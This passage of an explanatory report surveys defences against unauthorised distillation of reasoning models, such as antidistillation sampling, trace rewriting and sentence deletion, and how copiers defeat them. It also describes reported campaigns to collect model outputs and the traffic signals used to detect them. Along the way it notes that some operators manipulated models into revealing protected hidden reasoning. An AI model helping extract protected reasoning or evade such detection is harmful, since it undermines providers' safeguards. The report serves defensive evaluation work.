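where g_u is the gradient for quality and g_a the gradient for protection. The fraction measures how far the quality update already serves protection. If it is 0.7, λ is zero and the update needs no extra push. If it is −0.3, the two conflict and λ rises to 0.8.

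When the teacher answers a customer, its scores are z + δ · A(h), where z is the original list of scores, A(h) is the adapter's correction and δ is a number from 0 to 1. The provider can adjust the correction's strength by changing δ, without retraining, which DOGe doesn't allow. The adapter also slows generation less than antidistillation sampling does. Generating a batch of text took 25.8 seconds with the plain teacher, 31.5 with the adapter and 89.2 with antidistillation sampling, which also needed almost twice the peak memory.

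Dao and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama student on GSM8K solutions, ran each setting three times, and had GPT-4o mini rate the text for fluency out of 100:

| Source of the solutions | Teacher's accuracy | Student's accuracy | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 89.4% | 57.5% | 97 |
| Antidistillation sampling, mild | 89.2% | 60.5% | 96 |
| Adapter, mild | 89.4% | 56.1% | 98 |
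| Antidistillation sampling, medium | 79.1% | 50.8% | 65 |
| Adapter, medium | 79.9% | 47.7% | 88 |
| Antidistillation sampling, strong | 66.3% | 40.4% | 37 |
| Adapter, strong | 68.2% | 39.2% | 79 |
| Student before training | | 43.5% | |

The adapter produces much more readable text, but protecting the teacher's solutions still lowers its accuracy nearly as much as before. At the mild setting, the student scores only 1.4 points below one trained on undefended solutions, which is less than the variation between runs. To bring the student below its untrained level, the teacher still has to lose about 20 points of accuracy, as in the 2025 experiment.

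Neither method prevented most of the student's improvement on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. The student scored 25.6% before training and 51.2% after training on undefended solutions. It still reached 47.0% with the strongest adapter and 43.6% with the strongest antidistillation sampling. Guessing among four options gives 25%, so some of the rise may come from learning the answer format.

### Editing the reasoning afterwards

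A provider can also change the teacher's output after it is generated. In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) have an assistant model rewrite the reasoning so that it is worse for training but leads to the right answer. They automate the search for a good rewriting instruction. A language model proposes several instructions, the assistant rewrites a batch of solutions under each one, and the researchers train proxy students on the original and rewritten versions. Each instruction's score is the average difference in accuracy between students trained on the two versions. The proposing model then receives the instructions with their scores and writes new ones.

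The teacher was again the 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1, and the assistant was gpt-oss-120b. Students trained on the rewritten solutions scored below 20% on both GSM8K and MATH, a reduction of up to 61%. The teacher's accuracy rose by about 3% on GSM8K and 22% on MATH. Since the students had received more correct answers than before, the harm must have come from the reasoning.

These are the strongest results for any of the methods, but the test setup favoured the defence. The teacher's accuracy rose because the assistant, which has about 17 times as many parameters, corrected the teacher's mistakes. A company protecting its best model has no stronger model to rewrite the replies, and would also have to pay to run a second model on every reply. Ma and colleagues also use rewriting to plant watermarks.

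Hartman, Choraria and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding in Plain Sight*, worry that a copier who notices altered solutions can discard them, so their method only deletes a limited number of whole sentences. It targets thought anchors, which are sentences with an unusually strong influence on the rest of the reasoning. To find them, the researchers pick out attention heads (the components through which a model draws on earlier text) that repeatedly focus on a few sentences. They then score each sentence by how much attention it gets through those heads from text several sentences later. They delete expressions of doubt first, then plans, then checks, starting with the highest-scoring sentences in each group. They leave the problem statement and the final answer unchanged.

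The method therefore cannot change the teacher's accuracy. In most tests, students did worse the more sentences it deleted, and deleting random sentences did much less harm. The method did not affect students' results on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, or the smallest Llama student's results on MATH. Hartman and colleagues expect it to fail wherever models reason without the kind of sentence it deletes.

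They also compared what the two kinds of defence do to solutions of MATH problems, with a limit of 2,048 tokens per solution:

| | No defence | Ten sentences deleted | Antidistillation sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 1,307 | 1,024 | 1,535 |
| Share of tokens that are repetition | 0% | 0% | 41% |
| Solutions cut off at the limit | 51% | 58% | 88% |
| Teacher's accuracy | 56.0% | 56.0% | 36.3% |

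Deleting parts of the solutions does not harm the teacher's answers, but it weakens the student less than antidistillation sampling does. A one-billion-parameter Gemma student scored 11.9% when trained on the solutions with deletions and 7.9% when trained on the sampling output.

The deletions are more noticeable on some measures than on others. A language model that judged the MATH solutions on a five-point scale gave the originals 4.62 and those with ten deletions 4.05. On GSM8K, where solutions are shorter, ten deletions lowered the score from 4.89 to 3.12 and twenty lowered it to 1.16. Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model. Ten deletions raised it by 46% on MATH, compared with 7% for antidistillation sampling, so a simple perplexity filter might catch deletions more easily than antidistillation sampling.

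Hartman and colleagues prove a limit on how far deletion can shift the distribution of the text:

KL(edited ‖ clean) ≤ k · m · log(1/γ),

where k is the number of separate deletions, m the number of previous tokens that affect the next one, and γ the smallest probability the model gives any token. The limit grows only in proportion to k, but it offers little reassurance in practice. With ten deletions, a memory of 100 tokens and a γ of 0.01, it is about 4,600 nats, while a divergence of just a few nats can be enough to tell two sources apart reliably.

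Some newer methods are meant to disturb users even less. *Answer-then-Edit* (2026) also changes the structure and wording of finished reasoning. Hartman and colleagues describe lossless anti-distillation sampling, which makes the random choices behind answers to similar prompts agree across accounts. Each customer sees ordinary text, but someone collecting answers through many accounts should get less variety.

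### What the user loses

A customer who reads the reasoning usually wants to check an answer, learn a method, or find out why a program went wrong. Misleading reasoning can be worse for these purposes than none. A reader knows to ignore a solution that repeats "fiber" for half a page, but a fluent argument with a faulty step may convince someone who would have caught the mistake if the argument had been clear.

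Deleting sentences from a teacher's reasoning can make it teach less. Suppose the teacher writes k = 20/30, then "Wait, I should multiply", then k = 600. Hartman and colleagues would remove expressions of doubt first, so the middle sentence would go. The reader would then see two values for k and no explanation of why the model dropped the first.

A defended model can keep its accuracy by giving the right answer after incoherent reasoning, which Dao and colleagues call anti-distillation hacking. To check for this, they read two solutions to each of 50 GSM8K problems, one from their adapter and one from antidistillation sampling, without knowing which was which. Both teachers scored about 79% at the settings used. The reasoning was correct, complete and consistent with the answer in 36 of the adapter's solutions and 31 of the other method's, a difference that could easily be chance. Among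 solutions with a correct answer, the reasoning failed this check in 6 of the adapter's 42 and 9 of the other method's 40. They did not check the undefended teacher's solutions, so some of these failures may be the model's ordinary mistakes.

DOGe has a similar problem. When Li and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Pro judge samples of the defended reasoning, it rated 19% to 31% of them unnatural, depending on the benchmark. Typically, the defended model hedges and checks its work more than it needs to. In rarer cases, it mixes languages and writes nonsense before giving the correct answer. Customers who pay by the token would also pay for this extra text.

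### Which methods leave the answer usable

| Method | What it alters | Extra work per reply | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antidistillation sampling | Every token as the teacher writes it | Two passes through a proxy per token | Less accurate as strength rises |
| DOGe | The teacher's final layer | None | Outside the mask; accuracy roughly unchanged in the original tests |
| Conflict-aware adapters | Every token's score | A small adapter | Less accurate as strength rises |
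| Trace rewriting | Finished reasoning | A second model rewrites the text | Kept or corrected |
| Sentence deletion | Finished reasoning | One pass through the teacher | Unchanged |

Only trace rewriting and sentence deletion are limited to the reasoning text. DOGe's protective training targets the reasoning, but the final layer it alters also produces the answer. With any of the three methods, a customer who only wants the value of f(40) should still get 15.

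The answers from antidistillation sampling and the adapters are probably less usable than their reported accuracy suggests. Savani and colleagues and Dao and colleagues both add a fixed "Final Answer" prompt after the reasoning, which makes the teacher state a result even if its text has become incoherent. A customer would benefit only if the provider also added this prompt.

Keeping the final answer correct also helps little when the customer has asked for an argument, such as a proof that there are infinitely many primes, because the reasoning is then everything the customer asked for.

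When the answer stays intact, copiers can use it too. They can use the teacher's correct answers and grades for reinforcement learning, even without the techniques that stronger copiers use to recover value from altered reasoning.

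## Testing a defence against a capable copier

Most tests of defences that alter a teacher's outputs assume a copier who asks each question once, trains a student on the answers as given, and stops there. A real copier can repeat questions, clean up the text, choose which examples to learn from, and go on to reinforcement learning. Three studies from 2026 tested antidistillation sampling against copiers with some of these abilities. This defence steers the teacher towards tokens that a proxy student learns badly from. In most of the studies' tests, it protected much less than the original results suggested.

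### Stating what the copier can do

Libon and colleagues argue that nobody can say whether a defence works without a threat model, which is a statement of what the adversary can do. Theirs has three parts, written (Q, D, P):

- Q, the query budget, is the total number of requests the copier can send to the teacher.
- D, the data budget, is the number of distinct prompts the copier has.
- P, the interface profile, covers what the copier can send (such as a system prompt or the first words of a reply), what the provider does to the output before returning it (such as filtering or summarising), and what comes back (text alone, or also log-probabilities and tool calls).

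They set no limit on computation on the copier's own machines, because the provider cannot limit it. They separate Q from D because good prompts are expensive to produce, while repeating a prompt costs only the price of a request. A copier with 1,000 prompts and 3,000 requests can send each prompt three times, or send each once and use the other 2,000 requests to repeat the prompts the teacher got wrong. With only 500 requests, the same copier has to choose which prompts to send.

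In the original tests of antidistillation sampling, DOGe, trace rewriting and sentence deletion, Q was always equal to D and the copier had a plain text interface.

### How the verdict changed with the copier

Libon and colleagues repeated the original test of antidistillation sampling to see how much those assumptions matter. They used the same models and the same 5,231 prompts, which make up 70% of a GSM8K question set. They focused on five strengths of the defence at which the teacher still answered at least 70% of questions correctly, and compared these with an undefended teacher whose temperature they had raised until its accuracy fell to the same level.

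| What the copier does | Requests | Result for the student |
|---|---|---|
| Trains on the text as received | 5,231 | Below its untrained accuracy at the stronger settings |
| Deletes repeated text first | 5,231 | Above its untrained accuracy at every setting |
| Also asks failed questions again | 10,462 or more | Almost level with the comparison at the three mildest settings |
| Makes as many requests as an honest customer would need | Depends on the strength | Almost level at the stronger settings too |
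| Also fixes the first word of each reply | Up to 20,924 | Almost level at every setting |

Deleting repetition needs no extra requests and no knowledge of the defence, so even the copier in the original test could have done it. When another language model also picked out meaningless tokens to delete, the student lost only about as much accuracy as the teacher did. Having the student model rephrase the solutions worked similarly at these strengths. But discarding solutions with wrong answers helped only marginally, and deleting improbable tokens as well as repetition made the student worse than deleting repetition alone.

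Repeating failed questions made little difference while Q equalled D, because each repeat used a request that could have gone to another prompt. It helped once the copier had spare requests. Repeats barely helped students of the comparison teacher, which suggests that the extra requests were undoing the defence and that more correct answers alone would not have helped.

The fourth copier in the table has what Libon and colleagues call the matched-utility budget, which is as many requests as an honest customer would need to get every answer right. The budget allows for repeat requests because a defence that makes the teacher less accurate also makes customers ask again. Suppose a defended teacher solves half the questions 95% of the time and the other half 45% of the time, for an average of 70%. A customer then needs an average of (1/0.95 + 1/0.45)/2 ≈ 1.64 attempts per question, so the copier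 gets 1.64 × D requests. This assumes that customers notice wrong answers, as a copier with an answer key always does, but someone who needs to know f(40) may not.

Real copiers may have far larger query budgets. Anthropic attributes more than 13 million exchanges to the Chinese developer MiniMax, about 2,500 times as many as in the original test.

Fixing the teacher's first word raised the student's accuracy by about five more points. Antidistillation sampling most easily changes the teacher's choice of token where the teacher is uncertain, and a fixed opening makes the teacher less uncertain about what follows. Fixing the first word isn't possible if the provider disallows prefilling, so the threat model should include the interface. These results come from one defence, one set of school-level problems and one 3-billion-parameter student, so they do not show how well other defences would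 work.

### A student that chooses what to learn from

The copier in *The Distillation Game* gets no extra requests and doesn't edit the text. It only decides how much weight to give each solution in training. The paper treats this as a game in which the provider moves first and the copier responds:

V(ε, ρ) = min over π_rel of max over π_eff of E[v(x, y)],

where KL(π_rel ‖ π_ref) ≤ ε and KL(π_eff ‖ π_rel) ≤ ρ, averaged over prompts.

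Here π_ref is the original teacher, π_rel is the altered teacher that customers see, and π_eff is the distribution the student trains on after reweighting. The value v(x, y) is how much the student gains from solution y to prompt x. The provider can move π_rel at most a distance ε from π_ref, because customers still need good answers. The copier can move π_eff at most a distance ρ from π_rel, because reweighting cannot create new solutions.

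If the other side's choice is fixed, each side's best response has a simple form:

π_eff(y | x) ∝ π_rel(y | x) · exp(η v(x, y)), π_rel(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(−λ v(x, y)).

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", and η and λ depend on the two budgets. The copier puts more weight on valuable solutions, and the provider makes them rarer. To estimate the value of a solution, the researchers use

v(x, y) = −∇L · ∇log q(y | x),

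where q is the student and L its loss on held-out problems. A solution has a high value if a small training step on it would lower that loss. This is the negative of the penalty in antidistillation sampling, so that defence approximates the provider's best response.

Suppose a training batch contains a clear derivation of f(40) with a value of 2 and a page of repeated words with a value of −2. An ordinary student gives each a weight of 50%. Weighting by value with η = 0.5, as in the experiments, makes the weights proportional to e^1 ≈ 2.72 and e^−1 ≈ 0.37, which normalise to 88% and 12%.

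The researchers also derived a cheaper defence, called Product-of-Experts. It uses a simpler value, the difference between the log-probabilities that the teacher and a proxy student give a solution. The provider's best response is then

π_rel(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^(1−γ) · q(y | x)^γ,

where q is now the proxy and γ the strength. In practice, the provider applies this one token at a time. If the teacher chooses multiplication over division 90% of the time at the crucial step in the f(40) problem, and the proxy does so 40% of the time, the blend at γ = 0.65 multiplies 62% of the time. The defence hides the teacher's advantage by giving some of it up.

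| Test and teacher | Teacher's accuracy | Ordinary student | Reweighting student | Generation time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, no defence | 87.2% | 57% | 56.7% | 1× |
| GSM8K, antidistillation sampling | 82.1% | 34% | 51.5% | 2.9× |
| GSM8K, Product-of-Experts | 81.6% | 39% | 49.5% | 1.6× |
| MATH, no defence | 61.8% | 15.2% | 15.3% | 1× |
| MATH, antidistillation sampling | 61.2% | 9.0% | 13.5% | 3.9× |
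| MATH, Product-of-Experts | 60.1% | 9.0% | 12.9% | 2.3× |

On GSM8K, antidistillation sampling lowered the ordinary student's score by 23 points, but the reweighting student's by only five and the teacher's by five. Reweighting needs solved held-out problems, which the ordinary student did not use, but this extra information alone cannot explain the difference, because it did not help students of the undefended teacher. Filtering out bad solutions helped less than reweighting. A copier could also clean the text or make more requests, so the paper treats its figures as a lower bound on what a copier could recover.

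### Training on after distillation

Neither study followed distillation with reinforcement learning. Javaheri and colleagues argue that a serious copier would, because developers usually train reasoning models this way. They first compared distillation alone, reinforcement learning alone, and the two in sequence, using the same questions for both kinds of training. The smallest student learned from a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, and the others from a 14-billion-parameter one. The table gives average scores on GSM8K and two harder sets of mathematics problems, Minerva Math and MATH500.

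| Student | Before training | Distillation | Reinforcement learning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 24.3% | 35.8% | 40.3% | 41.6% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 34.5% | 61.1% | 64.6% | 65.1% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 64.5% | 71.6% | 72.6% | 73.1% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 2.2% | 19.8% | 24.3% | 30.5% |
| Gemma, 2 billion | 10.6% | 13.5% | 14.7% | 21.5% |

Combining distillation with reinforcement learning worked best for every student. Adding distillation to reinforcement learning raised the Llama and Gemma students' scores by six to seven points but the Qwen students' by only about one, so how much a teacher helps depends heavily on the model the copier starts with.

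Reinforcement learning alone also beat distillation alone for all five, whereas in DeepSeek's experiment with a 32-billion-parameter model, the distilled version scored higher in every comparison. The experiments differ in too many ways to show which method is better. The students in this study were trained on only one solution per question, from a much weaker teacher than R1. The tests also cut answers off at 2,048 tokens, which may penalise students that learn to reason at length. When the researchers used Qwen3-14B, a newer reasoning model, as the teacher, a 7-billion-parameter student's average fell from 80.1% to 54.4%.

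To see why the combination works, Javaheri and colleagues sampled 256 answers to each question and measured pass@k for k up to 128. Reinforcement learning raised pass@1 more than distillation did, but distillation raised pass@k more at large k. Students trained with both had the highest pass@1 and, in some cases, the highest pass@k.

The researchers explain this by the direction of the KL divergence. Fine-tuning on a teacher's text reduces the forward KL, which encourages a broad range of answers, including some wrong ones, while reinforcement learning concentrates probability on solutions that already succeed. Distillation can therefore raise a student's success rate on a problem enough for reinforcement learning to improve it further. If a student solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, a group of eight attempts has a 0.8% chance of containing a success. If distillation raises the rate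 to one in 20, that chance rises to 34%, and the problem starts to contribute to training.

So a copier only needs the teacher's solutions to help its student succeed occasionally. A defence that lowers the student's accuracy without removing those successes may have no lasting effect.

### Altered outputs after reinforcement learning

Javaheri and colleagues tested this with antidistillation sampling at strengths that cost the teacher 10%, 30% and 86% of its accuracy. They used the smallest Qwen student, and then repeated the two milder settings with the Llama student and a 7-billion-parameter teacher. The scores are averages over the same three tests:

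| Teacher's text | Qwen, before reinforcement learning | Qwen, after | Llama, before | Llama, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.3% | 40.3% | 12.1% | 24.3% |
| Unaltered | 38.0% | 40.6% | 18.5% | 27.9% |
| Altered, teacher loses 10% | 34.9% | 40.8% | 17.1% | 22.3% |
| Altered, teacher loses 30% | 30.7% | 41.3% | 14.0% | 21.4% |
| Altered, teacher loses 86% | 13.1% | 34.3% | | |

For the Qwen student, the two milder settings looked effective after distillation, lowering its score by three and seven points, but these differences vanished after reinforcement learning. The researchers conclude that tests without reinforcement learning can give a false sense of security.

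That warning is fair, but the Qwen result doesn't show that the defence failed to protect anything. After reinforcement learning, the student of the unaltered teacher was only 0.3 points ahead of a student with no teacher, so there was almost no lasting benefit for a defence to remove.

With Llama, the unaltered text did have a lasting benefit of 3.6 points, which the defence removed. Both students trained on altered text ended below the one without a teacher, and at the mildest setting the loss grew from 1.4 points to 5.6. Javaheri and colleagues acknowledge that the defence can sometimes work, but suggest that these students may just have had a worse teacher. They also doubt that any provider would accept a 10% loss of accuracy. The copier in this experiment did not delete repetition, ask again or reweight, so the Llama result may not hold against a more capable copier.

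### What reasoning summaries taught

Providers that return summaries of traces leave the visible answer intact, so this defence harms customers less. Javaheri and colleagues first tested it with an open teacher, where they had both the complete traces and the summaries. One Llama student learned from the full traces and another from solutions reconstructed from the summaries.

| Llama student after reinforcement learning | GSM8K | Minerva Math | MATH500 |
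|---|---|---|---|
| No teacher | 40.7% | 17.3% | 14.8% |
| Full traces | 48.7% | 23.6% | 19.4% |
| Reconstructed from summaries | 36.7% | 22.5% | 21.0% |

Before reinforcement learning, the student trained on the summaries was five points behind on average (14.9% against 19.8%). Afterwards it was level on the two harder tests, where it scored five to six points higher than a student with no teacher. On GSM8K it was still 12 points behind and scored lower than the student with no teacher. A second round of both kinds of training, on harder questions, closed the 12-point gap on GSM8K (49.0% against 48.4%) but left it two to three points behind on the harder tests.

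Two controls tested where the gain came from. Training on the summaries without reconstruction had no lasting benefit. Training on solutions that the reconstructing model wrote without the summaries also had no lasting benefit, so that model had not simply acted as a second teacher.

The researchers then used summaries from Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 3.6. They had complete traces for comparison from only the first two. Students trained on those traces averaged 29.1% and 28.8% after reinforcement learning, compared with 24.3% without a teacher. Students trained on the reconstructed solutions did about as well on the harder tests. The researchers reported their results to all three companies before publication.

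These experiments cover only mathematics and students of at most 3 billion parameters. The researchers left out the companies' strongest models, partly for safety reasons and partly because they could not train students large enough to benefit. The result also rests on one student model, because Qwen students performed the same whether they had learned from full traces, summaries or nothing, and the other models the researchers tried were too weak.

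Claude's hidden reasoning traces were also short, with a median length of 175 tokens, so a summary can keep nearly everything important. A summary of a 20,000-token trace with many abandoned attempts would probably lose more.

Anthropic has tested its summaries, including those of the text its models write between tool calls, by fine-tuning base models on real transcripts. According to rud.is, the summaries clearly reduced these student models' gains in programming and cyber-offence, but results in biology were mixed. It also reports that Anthropic calls the defences "not yet highly robust" against deliberate attempts to get around them. Javaheri and colleagues point out that the evaluation did not go on to include reinforcement learning.

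### A test protocol

None of these studies combined extra requests, cleaning, reweighting and reinforcement learning in one copier. A test that did could follow these steps:

1. **State the threat model.** Write down Q, D and P before the test, and report results for several values of Q, including several requests per prompt. The interface should match the one the provider will actually use, and a change to it calls for a new test.

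2. **Train the controls.** One student should have no teacher, one the teacher's unaltered text, and one only questions with their final answers. Another should learn from a teacher made equally inaccurate by a higher temperature, to separate the effect of the defence from that of a worse teacher. The answers-only control can change the picture. In *The Distillation Game*, a student trained on answers alone scored 3% on GSM8K, compared with 52% to 55% for students of three commercial models' reasoning. On MATH it scored 11%, compared with 12% to 16%. All students also need the same prompt and answer format. Javaheri and colleagues report averages of both 2.2% and 12.1% for the same untrained Llama model, presumably because the prompts differed.

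3. **Use hard tasks that nobody trained on.** The teacher should solve them often and the student without a teacher seldom, or there is nothing to transfer. Report pass@k at large k as well as pass@1. The test also needs enough problems and several training runs. With 500 problems, a score of 20% has a standard error of 1.8 points, so the 1.6 points between the two students of traces and summaries on MATH500 mean little.

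4. **Let the copier adapt.** Assume it knows how the defence works, and count its best result. Ngo and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *Antidistillation is Cheap*, show how much the choice of adversary matters. Their defence makes the teacher reason in awkward styles, with digressions and false starts, when it serves suspected copiers. An older paraphrasing model did not repair the text, but a general-purpose model with 14 billion parameters did. The copier should also try the teacher's grades and tasks. In *JudgeStealer* (2026), a defence that retrains the teacher's final layer barely affected a student that was copying its ability to judge answers.

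5. **Continue training.** Give every student, including the controls, the same reinforcement learning until its scores level off. Then repeat both stages at least once, since a second round changed the comparison between summaries and full traces.

6. **Measure what customers lose.** This includes accuracy on the first attempt, without a forced final answer, as well as readable reasoning, speed and price. If the defence applies only to suspected copiers, the test must also count the honest customers it catches and the copiers it misses. Ngo and Chattopadhyay found that students learned about as well as usual when half or fewer of their training examples were altered, and that the damage became pronounced only at 75%.

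7. **Calculate the share of the benefit that the defence removes.** Let R be the final score without a teacher, U the score with unaltered text, and A the best score any copier reached with altered text. A copier can always ignore the teacher, so

share removed = (U − max(A, R)) / (U − R).

On the two harder tests, the summaries removed none of the benefit of full traces in the first round. Antidistillation sampling at its mildest setting removed all of it for the Llama student. For the Qwen student, U − R was only 0.3 points, which is too small to draw a conclusion from.

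A provider could reasonably call a defence effective within the stated threat model if U − R is clearly larger than the noise, the share removed stays high against the strongest copier, and customers lose less than a limit set in advance. The result should also hold for students from at least two model families and in more than one subject. Antidistillation sampling on Llama has so far met only the first of these conditions, and it reduced the teacher's accuracy by a tenth.

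## Detecting large-scale collection in customer traffic

A provider that wants to limit, refuse or alter answers only for copiers has to identify them among its customers. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all say they have found distillation campaigns, which are organised, large-scale efforts to collect a model's outputs to train another developer's model, in their traffic. Outsiders can check little of what the companies report, and most of the signs the companies look for also appear in ordinary business use.

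### The campaigns Anthropic reports

In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. An exchange is one request and its reply. MiniMax accounted for about four fifths of them, Moonshot for a fifth, and DeepSeek for less than 1%. In September, Anthropic added four more Chinese developers and much larger totals:

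| Developer | Exchanges, February report | Exchanges, September report | What Anthropic says it sought |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No total | Coding by agents, tool use |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July | Agents, coding, data analysis, vision; later, reasoning traces |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July | Reasoning, grading, replies on censored topics |
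| Alibaba | | Over 151 million, May to July | Reasoning traces for software engineering and long agent tasks |
| Zhipu | | Over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July | Reasoning traces, grading, new tasks |
| Xiaomi | | Over 400,000 in 20 days of March and April | Cleaned-up coding sessions, grading |
| SenseTime | | No total | Transcripts bought from data vendors |

DeepSeek's traffic in the February report was small but varied. Some prompts had Claude score answers against a rubric, a list of marking criteria, so that Claude served as the reward model for reinforcement learning. Others gave Claude a finished answer and asked it to write out the reasoning that might have led to it. DeepSeek also asked for harmless ways to answer questions about dissidents and party leaders. Anthropic thinks DeepSeek probably did this to teach its own models to avoid censored topics.

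The five totals in the September report add up to about 190 million exchanges, twelve times the February figure. Some of the increase may come from better detection, and the totals do not all measure the same thing. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and returned Claude's answers. Moonshot saved at least some of these exchanges for training. Zhipu used most of its requests to have Claude tidy up reasoning that Zhipu had already collected. The number of exchanges is therefore a poor measure of how much training material a developer obtained.

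### What Google and OpenAI report

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a campaign of over 100,000 prompts that tried to make Gemini reveal its full reasoning in the user's language. Because the questions covered many subjects, Google infers that the campaign aimed to copy Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. Google says its systems recognised the campaign in real time. It does not accuse a particular company or country, but attributes such attempts generally to private companies and researchers around the world.

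In a February memo to a US House committee, OpenAI said that accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had reached its models through third-party routers that hid the source of the requests, as Seetharaman and Arámburo reported for Reuters. The memo also suggested that OpenAI's attempts to block distillation had not ended it, according to the Taipei Times (2026).

OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published in September, describes an operation to obtain hidden reasoning from OpenAI's models, which began in early July. The operators manipulated the models into writing out the protected reasoning, without breaking OpenAI's encryption. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026), adds that more than 4,000 users sent 16,000 such requests on 24 and 25 July, counting attempts whether or not they succeeded. OpenAI linked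 the core of the operation to people associated with Moonshot, but Johnson's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) points out that the company offered no hard evidence for this.

By November, OpenAI was acting against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes two kinds of defence, one that screens individual requests and replies and one that looks for coordinated campaigns.

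### The American advisory

On 8 September 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI issued a joint advisory, which WaterISAC's *China-Based AI Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) lists as AA26-251A. The agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu (named as Z.ai) of collecting outputs from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024.

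CISA's alert, carried in Manufacturing Business Technology's *CISA Releases Advisory on China-Based Attacks Targeting AI Companies*, lists the routes the companies used, including the providers' own developer interfaces, cloud platforms, aggregators that sell many models through one interface, shared premium subscriptions and proxy networks. Some of the proxies are "transfer stations", grey-market services that resell access to people in places the provider does not serve.

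CISA recommends three immediate actions:

- Providers should look for abnormal prompts, accounts, networks and behaviour.
- They should subtly alter their responses when they suspect malicious distillation.
- They should share intelligence with one another, with cloud platforms and with aggregators.

Sharing matters because the companies spread their operations across many providers so that none of them sees the whole, according to the NSA's release as given in Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns*.

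The agencies' account only partly matches Anthropic's. They name StepFun, which Anthropic does not, and leave out Xiaomi and SenseTime. According to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026), they also say Moonshot used Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic says only one distillation case in its September report involved Fable, and that case appears to be Zhipu's abandoned attempt to collect cybersecurity solutions. The agencies may have had evidence that Anthropic left out.

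### What outsiders can check

Nearly all the evidence comes from records that only the accusers hold:

| Claim | Basis the accuser gives | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers of exchanges and accounts | The provider's own records | Nothing |
| MiniMax ran a campaign | Request metadata, infrastructure, and timing that fits its product plans | The public product plans, but not the traffic |
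| Moonshot ran a campaign | Metadata that matches senior employees' public profiles | The profiles, but not the metadata |
| Moonshot was behind OpenAI's July case | OpenAI's own assessment | Nothing |
| The Chinese government probably knew | The agencies' inference | Nothing |

Anthropic could have published more about the distillation cases. For a dating-app scam in the same September report, it lists web domains and a network address that other companies can look up in their own records, but it lists none for distillation. Publishing such details might help collectors work out how Anthropic found them, but without them readers have to take its attribution on trust.

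Anthropic sometimes had better evidence of purpose than traffic patterns. It says SenseTime used Claude to write its distillation software and to launch and monitor training runs. If so, SenseTime's requests showed what it was doing. Without such requests, a provider can see that someone is collecting answers but has to infer why.

The agencies allege that the Chinese state was probably aware of the campaigns, but they do not say that it directed them, as The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* stresses. None of the six companies answered The Next Web's request for comment. China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The ministry described distillation as a neutral and common technique, and said some American companies had disclosed distilling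 Chinese models. This response does not answer the specific allegations about false identities and stolen payment cards, but the accusers have not published the records others would need to settle them.

Large-scale covert collection probably happens, since several providers report similar operations. The evidence for particular totals, and for who was behind each network, is much weaker. The providers also compete with the developers they accuse, and Anthropic and OpenAI cite the campaigns to argue for tighter American export controls on chips.

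### Signals in the traffic

Anthropic identifies a distillation campaign mainly by heavy traffic on a few subjects, highly repetitive prompts, and content that would make good training data. The advisory adds several signs at the level of accounts, which CyberInsider, a security news site, summarises. Each has an innocent counterpart:

| Signal | In a campaign | In ordinary use |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | Company-sized traffic on a consumer subscription; a new account that reaches its limit at once; activity day and night | A small firm that runs programming agents overnight |
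| Repeated prompt structure | Tens of thousands of variations on one template | Any application that inserts its users' questions into a fixed prompt |
| Narrow targets | Only coding, tool use or reasoning | A company that sells a coding tool |
| Synchronised accounts | Identical timing, and a joint move to each new model | Employees who use the same software |
| Payment and network links | One card behind many accounts; one account at many addresses | A university network; staff who travel |
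| Requests to explain reasoning | The same instruction attached to every question | A student or an auditor who wants to see the steps |

eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) likewise warns that heavy business use can look similar, so that volume alone proves nothing. The reported totals also show that a large campaign can involve little traffic per account. Dividing the published figures gives these averages:

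| Activity | Accounts or users | Requests per account per day |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba's traffic at its peak | Over 3,500 | About 850 |
| Moonshot's forwarding of customer requests, over ten days | 5,380 | About 6 |
| Xiaomi's campaign, over 20 days | Over 1,500 | About 13 |
| Attempts to extract OpenAI's reasoning, over two days | Over 4,000 | About 2 |

Some accounts were probably active for only part of each period, so the true daily rates may be higher. A volume limit might still catch an account that makes 850 requests a day, but it would not catch one that makes six.

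A provider can instead compare requests across accounts. One request to find f(40) from f(30) = 20 looks like homework. If 300 accounts with no visible connection send 20,000 versions of the problem with different numbers, someone is probably building a training set. To find this pattern, the provider has to group prompts by structure and subject, regardless of sender, and count the accounts behind each group. In a similar example from Anthropic, a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and show its full reasoning is harmless by itself, but Anthropic received variations of prompts like it tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

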